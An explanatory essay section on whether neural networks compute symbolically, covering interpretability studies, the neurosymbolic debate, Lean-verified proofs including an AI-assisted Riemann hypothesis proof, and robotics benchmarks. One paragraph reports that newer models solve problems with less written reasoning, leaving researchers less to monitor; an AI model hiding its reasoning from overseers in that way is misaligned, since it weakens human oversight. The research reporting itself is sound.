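Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found even less of an algorithm when they studied arithmetic in four language models. Many of the neurons that mattered each responded to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or with a certain last digit, and raised the probability of every answer that fit the pattern.

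For example, suppose three neurons are active when a model computes 73 + 85. One boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts those from 130 to 165, and the third boosts those ending in 8. The numbers 138, 160 and 168 are each boosted by two neurons, but only 158 is boosted by all three. Together the neurons get the sum right, although none of them can add on its own. In the actual models, disabling the neurons whose patterns fitted a particular problem hurt performance much more than disabling the same number of other important neurons.

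The Othello network works in a similar way. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and three other researchers studied how it computes the state of the board and found many neurons that followed narrow rules about a few squares, such as what happens to one disc if somebody has just played in a certain corner and the squares in between are occupied. Someone programming Othello would write a single rule for all directions and all squares. So a network can have a tidy internal picture of the board even if it produces that picture with many narrow rules.

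### Implementing a procedure, approximating it or doing neither

Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2021. You write down a symbolic procedure with named steps and match each step to part of the network's state. Then you patch that part from one run into another and check whether the output changes exactly as the procedure predicts for the same change to that step. If it always does, whatever inputs you choose, the network implements the procedure. If it usually does, but the result depends on the particular words or numbers, the network approximates the procedure. If it rarely does, the network does neither, even if its answers are good.

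By this standard, the findings divide roughly as follows:

| Finding | Symbolic procedure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in small models | Find the last match and copy what followed | Close to implementing it |
| Li and Webb's networks, with varied data | Work out the roles, then apply them | Close to implementing it |
| Three stages in language models | Turn words into variables, continue the pattern, turn back | Approximating it |
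| Claude's 36 + 59 | Add the digits in columns and carry | Approximating it: the last digit is exact, the rest an estimate |
| Nanda's network | Add the digits in columns and carry | Neither |
| Narrow rules for arithmetic | Add the digits in columns and carry | Neither |

Yang and colleagues found that the output of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words, though part of it contained almost none. They leave open whether the models implement symbolic processes or approximate them. They also point out that the same question arises about people, whose reasoning also depends on its content.

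Whether a network counts as following a procedure also depends on which procedure you write down. Nanda's network does neither for column addition, but it passes easily if the procedure is just "find the sum, then state it". Marr would have said that the network and column addition compute the same thing in different ways. A claim that a network "implements a symbolic procedure" is therefore nearly empty unless it specifies the procedure in some detail.

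A more serious problem is that the test allows some freedom in how to match steps to states. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the match can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also got perfect scores from language models with random weights. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only simple matches, such as adding or subtracting a fixed pattern, as Li and Webb did. But nobody has shown that a brain or a network must keep its symbols in a simple form. Griffiths and colleagues write that philosophers and scientists still need to work out when one kind of system counts as implementing another.

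Transformers can run symbolic programs. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, 2025) describes a programming language that can in principle express any computation, and whose programs can be turned into transformers. This shows what a transformer can compute if somebody sets its weights, but not what training will produce.

Yang and colleagues think their results count against the view that networks need built-in symbols, which seems right, since nobody built any in. But they also suggest that networks can acquire human-like abstract reasoning only by developing their own symbols, which is more than their evidence shows. Disabling the heads ruins these models' performance, so these models need them, but another network might do the same task differently. Some of Li and Webb's later networks did, at least on ordinary test questions. For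 arithmetic, the claim is clearly wrong, because rotation gives exact answers without any symbols for digits.

### Whether one neuron carries one concept

All this work depends on choosing the right parts to look at. For years most researchers thought that neurons, though the obvious choice, were the wrong one, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard example of a neuron in a vision network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the neurons' activity as a combination of a few items from a much longer list of "features".

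In January 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that explanations in terms of neurons could be as compact as those in terms of these features. In October Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that the field had misread its own evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction as a "neuron pole". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

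Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs developed them by building on earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its jobs unrelated. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, so the choice of tools and standards greatly affects the results.

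In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of a language model's neuron activations at each step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

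In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts to the output at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that changing selected neurons steers a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need extra training.

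The main objection so far is that an explanation may have too many parts to follow, even if every part is easy to describe. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the test of Tigges and colleagues to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger. But the largest model still needs about 20 times as many neurons for each token as the smallest, because it has so many more in total.

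This dispute matters less to the question of symbols than one might expect. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of a network without systematic thought was an imaginary one with a unit for each whole statement, and those units are as clean as neurons can be. Smolensky's network represents the full structure of a sentence even though no unit stands for John. Clean neurons would make it much easier to find out which rules a network follows, but they would be compatible with any answer to the question of symbols.

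### How much remains unexplained

Every mechanism described here covers one small task. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. His reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the worry that reading what models write will catch fewer problems. The team now focuses on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

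This leaves a large gap in the evidence on both sides. Nobody can list the mechanisms that a leading model uses to prove a theorem or write a program, so nobody knows what share of them is symbolic. The mechanisms found so far may also be the easiest ones to find, since a rule with three clear stages is easier to recognize than thousands of overlapping heuristics. The gap may be widening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves researchers with fewer written steps to compare with what happens inside the model.

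## Networks that use code, search and proof checkers

Symbols are much easier to study outside a network than inside one, because engineers can switch the external ones off. They can test a language model on the same problems with and without a program interpreter, and the difference in scores shows what the interpreter contributed. Gary Marcus, who has argued for neurosymbolic systems for about thirty years, thinks such comparisons have proved him right.

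### Marcus's case

In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4, a language model that used 100 times as much computation as Grok 2, according to xAI's owner, Elon Musk. One launch chart showed results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Extra training brought smaller and smaller gains when the model worked without tools, but scores were much higher when it could use them. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, took the chart as strong evidence that symbols succeed where size alone does not. He also found that OpenAI's o3 could build correct crossword grids when it wrote code, while a version of ChatGPT that apparently worked without code produced entries like "RCRCT".

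The chart is weaker evidence than the crosswords because Grok 4 had web search as well as a code interpreter, and the chart doesn't separate looking up facts from computing answers.

Marcus's next example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, which lets Claude read files, write programs and run them. After its source code leaked, Marcus reported in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026) that its 3,167-line core had 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. He considered this old-fashioned symbolic AI and concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

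The leak shows that the rules exist, but not how much they help. Almost any large program has many if-then rules, including programs that nobody would call intelligent. To find out what the rules contribute, somebody would have to run the same model with a much simpler harness. The ARC-AGI-3 games have in effect provided the reverse experiment, in which the harness stays fixed and the models change. Claude's best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and December 2026, and that gain must have come from the models.

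In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that AI needs more than scaling, and consider neurosymbolic methods the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with reliable reasoning. They also call the field a "broad church", and its breadth makes the claim of vindication hard to assess. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus counted any system that uses both symbols and neural networks as a hybrid, even if the network learned its symbols from data.

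### Why both sides claim AlphaGo

Marcus quotes François Chollet, who wrote that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, and that AlphaGo was too. AlphaGo's networks guided a conventional search program, and its successor AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without search. The chess program Stockfish has since become a hybrid by adding a neural network to its search, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025).

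In the same article, Sutton holds to the bitter lesson and says that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element" is probably a mistake. But he too can cite AlphaGo as support, since search is one of the two methods his essay recommends. Sutton objects to building in people's knowledge of a subject, while Marcus defends operations on symbols, whoever designed them. Both can approve of a Python interpreter, because it operates on symbols but contains no knowledge of chess or chemistry.

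If Sutton is right, rules like the 486 branches in Claude Code will become less useful as models improve, and developers will eventually delete them. Marcus's view implies that developers will keep needing such rules or will replace them with better symbolic code.

Hand-made symbolic parts can greatly reduce the data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who trained at MIT, uses a neural network to recognize objects in a picture and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao told Nature that a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, the hybrid still reaches 92%. But as with convolution, a network with enough data can reach high accuracy without the built-in structure.

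### Whether a tool is part of a mind

An obvious objection to Marcus is that a tool, such as a calculator, is not part of the mind that uses it. In an online discussion of his essay, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called his argument a surrender and wrote that if giving a model Python counts as a win for Marcus, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022.

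The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some tools are part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. In their view, the notebook's contents are among Otto's beliefs. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are similar to Otto's notebook, because Astra wrote them itself and relied on them at every turn. A Python interpreter that a model calls only occasionally is more like a calculator.

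For engineering, it matters little whether a code interpreter counts as part of a mind. Marcus is mostly talking about whole systems, which can need an interpreter either way. The objection does count against anyone who sees that models do better with Python and concludes that thinking consists of manipulating symbols.

It also matters which part does the difficult work. Take the problem about Oliver's kiwis, where five of the fruit are smaller than average and the right answer is 190. A model with an interpreter might write

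44 + 58 + 2 × 44 − 5

and Python would return 185. The arithmetic is perfect and the answer is wrong, because the network decided what to compute. For the same reason, attaching a symbolic system to a weak network achieves little. Marcus and Doug Lenat, who founded the common-sense database Cyc, once asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object on a certain date into Cyc's logical language. The result looked right at first, but one of its statements implied that the date was touching the object.

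### Three lines of Lean

Mathematics is a good place to separate the work of a network from the work of a symbolic tool, because a program can check a finished proof without any help from the network that wrote it. Lean is a programming language designed for this. Here is a complete proof in Lean:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop)
    (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line contains the theorem's name and introduces P and Q, which can be any two statements. The second line contains the assumption that P and Q are both true, labelled h, followed by the claim to be proved, "Q and P". The third line is the proof. The rule And.intro combines a proof of Q and a proof of P, in that order, into a proof of "Q and P". The right half of h proves Q and the left half proves P, so Lean accepts the proof. If you swap h.right and h.left, Lean reports an error, because the rule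 requires a proof of Q first and h.left is a proof of P.

Checking a long proof takes a huge number of steps like this one, and none of them tests whether the second line means what its author intended. If you assume by mistake that P is both true and false, you can prove that 1 = 2, and Lean will correctly accept the proof, since anything follows from a contradiction. So people still have to read the statement of a theorem carefully, even if they never read the proof.

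Lean can also have bugs. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a bogus few-line proof that Lean marked as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Mathematicians guard against this by running important proofs through several independently written checkers.

### Three years of the Mathematical Olympiad

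In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. Their score was enough for a silver medal. Both systems used symbolic software while searching for proofs. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean and learned from the ones that Lean accepted, and AlphaGeometry passed a network's suggestions to a program that deduced their consequences. Marcus (2024) responded that week with an essay titled *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*.

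The next year's results don't fit that view nearly so well.

| Year | System | Language of the proofs | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry | Lean and other formal languages, with experts translating | 2–3 days | Silver level |
| 2025 | An advanced version of Gemini | Ordinary language | 4.5 hours a session | Gold, 35 of 42 points |
| 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | Ordinary language | 4.5 hours a session | Gold level |

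Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini worked entirely in ordinary language, from the official problems to the finished proofs. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that OpenAI's model had "no tools or internet". That model is a counterexample to the claim that a system needs outside symbolic tools to solve olympiad problems.

The comparison isn't controlled, because the 2025 networks were also newer and probably much stronger. Symbolic programs may also have played a part in their training. Marcus suspects that companies train many of their models on data generated by symbolic rules. He also counts trying several solutions and combining the results as a technique borrowed from symbolic AI. But if trying a problem several times is enough to make a system symbolic, hardly any system counts as a pure neural network.

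In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score at a top maths contest, the first by any AI (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). The scores don't show whether the models used symbolic tools, so OpenAI's 2025 result is still the better evidence about whether networks need them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that all the "non-trivial" points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that if the conjecture is true, the count of primes up to any size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

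On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no accompanying paper. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

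1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is the right one. Experts had already examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people had found.
3. The theorem at the end of Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step of the proof is valid, according to Lean's own checker and several others.

The extra checkers were a sensible precaution. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the code ran on Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the bug that Trail of Bits found. But nanoda, a checker with a separately written core, also accepted the whole proof, in less than 28 minutes. Another checker, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

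### What Claude did and what Lean did

The ideas came from Alpöge and Claude, not from Lean. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes steering the work towards a combination of two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude's contributions included proposing how long a chain of certain constructions, called theta lifts, would have to be. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians. It is the kind of suggestion mathematicians make in conversation, and Lean would not have produced it. The announcement mentions the formalization separately, as something Alpöge and Claude had also done, which suggests that the ideas came first.

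An earlier result followed the same order more clearly. In August 2026 Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians did so, while Claude and another employee translated the proof into Lean, a proof checker. Ordinary code probably helped with the search, since Claude wrote hundreds of Python scripts during the project, but Lean was used only after there was a proof to check.

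With Fermat's Last Theorem, discovery and checking were completely separate. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, in 129 pages of ordinary mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely by itself, wrote a Lean version in 11 days. Lean contributed nothing to finding that the theorem was true. Claude's millions of lines of consistent formal logic are still impressive, especially compared with GPT-3's attempt to write in Cyc's language.

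Lean probably helped Claude construct the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as well as check it. Lean rejects faulty steps when they are compiled, and Claude very likely hit and fixed many such errors while writing 17 million lines. It is unknown whether Claude could have completed a correct proof of that length without this help. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same starting ideas, withholding Lean until the model said it had finished, and then checking the result.

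Lean was certainly needed to know that the proof was right. Rubinstein (2026), who ran a separate set of checks for *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also began a guide for human readers. Two days after the announcement, the guide had reached 265 pages, but it still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses and relied on the Lean code in places. Rubinstein has since checked a much shorter version of the proof, with about 76,000 lines. The shorter version should make it easier for people to understand the argument for themselves, and they will then depend less on Lean.

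### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The route to the Riemann proof started from one of OpenAI's results. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The Xena Project, a blog about Lean, reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check.

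About 325 of the manuscripts include a formal proof, and nearly 400 have only an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. So OpenAI's model could evidently present new mathematics without a formal proof. But these figures don't show whether the model used Lean while it worked, or whether Lean helped. To test whether Lean helped, OpenAI would have to run the same 4,000 problems with and without it, and have the same judges mark both sets.

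The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. Readers can easily miss a wrong sign, but it would normally make a formal proof fail. This is the strongest practical argument for a proof checker, and it would also apply to a human author who posted 722 papers in one day. OpenAI had been more careful in September with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It put those results fully into Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

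### A robot plays the Tower of Hanoi

Marcus's favourite recent evidence comes from robotics. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a neurosymbolic system with π0 on a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which a simulated robot arm moves blocks instead of disks. π0 is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

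The neurosymbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking one block on another and never saw a complete game of Towers of Hanoi. It worked out symbolic rules for which moves are possible and trained a small network to carry out each kind of move. A conventional planning program then found the sequence of moves. The researchers trained two versions of π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games with three blocks. One version received only the instruction to play the game, while the other received the correct next step each time, as if from a perfect planner.

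| | π0 alone | π0 with a perfect plan | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Game with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Game with four blocks, new to all | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block game | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

Training the neurosymbolic system took 34 minutes instead of more than a day and a half, and used about an eightieth of the energy. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026) presents the study as support for *The Illusion of Thinking*, with networks again working well on small towers and collapsing on larger ones. But a score of 34% on the smallest tower is poor, and the reason for it has little to do with planning.

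A three-block game takes seven moves. If π0 succeeds at each move 87% of the time, its chance of getting through all seven is

0.87⁷ ≈ 38%

which is close to the 34% it scored. The same sum for the neurosymbolic system gives 0.99⁷ ≈ 93%, close to its 95%. This is a rough calculation, because π0's failures tended to come early in the game. Still, it suggests that clumsiness accounts for most of the gap on three blocks. Duggan and colleagues say much the same. Most of π0's failures came from missing a block or its target, and not from choosing the wrong order.

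The results in the middle column fit Marcus's view least well. Giving π0 a perfect plan is the closest the study comes to adding a symbolic planner to an otherwise similar network, yet the version given the plan did worse. This shows that a correct plan is useless to a network that can't carry it out. It doesn't show that plans are harmful, because the two versions were trained differently and the one given the plan was much worse even at single moves.

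The four-block game is better evidence for the neurosymbolic side. Both versions of π0 started on the three-block solution they had been trained on, even when instructed to put the first block somewhere else. The neurosymbolic system planned the longer game. But it also had a separately trained object detector, a different way of controlling the arm, and labels that people had added to the demonstrations, so its success can't be attributed to the planner alone. The planning didn't have to be symbolic either. GPT-5 produced optimal plans 84% of the time, and the rest were invalid. That is too unreliable for a factory, but GPT-5 was already an old model by the end of 2026.

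These results came from a simulator, on a puzzle that suits a symbolic planner perfectly. Two studies with real robots found smaller benefits. *SkipVLA* (2026) used classical planning to skip some of the steps at which a robot would otherwise run its network. With a later model from the π0 family, the robot stacked a tower in 17 of 20 attempts instead of 14, a difference that could easily be luck. It also used 29% less energy on average across three tasks. *NS-VLA* (2026) reports 60% success for a network with added symbolic structure, against 40% for a rival network. The lead was 20 points on every kind of task, including those that chain two skills together, which suggests that the symbols did not mainly help with combining skills.

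The MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that the quarrel is a distraction. "I'm a magpie," she said. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better."

### A version of the claim that could fail

For a builder that is a good policy, but it doesn't tell anyone what capable systems need. Some versions of the neurosymbolic claim can't be wrong. If any symbolic code around a network counts, every language model qualifies, since ordinary software feeds it text and collects its answers. Other versions make predictions:

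| Claim | What would refute it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Successful systems contain symbolic code somewhere | Nothing, because all software does | None needed |
| Symbolic tools improve results on a given task | The same model doing as well without them | True of search in Go; mixed for school mathematics |
| A given task can't be done without outside symbolic tools | One system that does it without them | Refuted for olympiad problems |
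| Networks can't learn to handle symbols reliably by themselves | A network that does so without outside help | Refuted for some tasks, open for others |

Marcus made the last of these claims about the networks of 2022. He sorted possible systems into those with symbolic machinery built in, those that can learn it, and those that can't, and put the deep learning of the time in the last group. One of his examples was Minerva, a Google model that did well on school mathematics but struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. His claim was a testable prediction about a kind of network, and the gold-level proofs that OpenAI's model wrote without tools are strong evidence against extending it to later ones. Marcus could answer that a model that writes out a proof is manipulating symbols, and that a system is still a hybrid if it learned to do this. He would then be right that the system uses symbols,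 but engineers wouldn't have needed to add the symbolic machinery.

None of the published comparisons is careful enough to test the claim about tools fairly. In a fair test, the models with and without tools would start from the same weights and have the same total computation, because a tool often saves a model from writing out thousands of words of reasoning. Developers would also train each copy for the conditions of its test, because a model that has always had a calculator may, like a person, do badly without one for lack of practice. The test would assess web search, a general interpreter and hand-written rules separately, since Sutton's argument applies only to hand-written rules.

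Researchers could then repeat the test with each new generation of models. If Marcus is right, the tools should keep their advantage on tasks that need exact reasoning, while on Sutton's view the advantage of hand-written rules should shrink towards zero. For some work, such as multiplying two 10,000-digit numbers, using tools will always be more efficient than having a network do the calculation itself.
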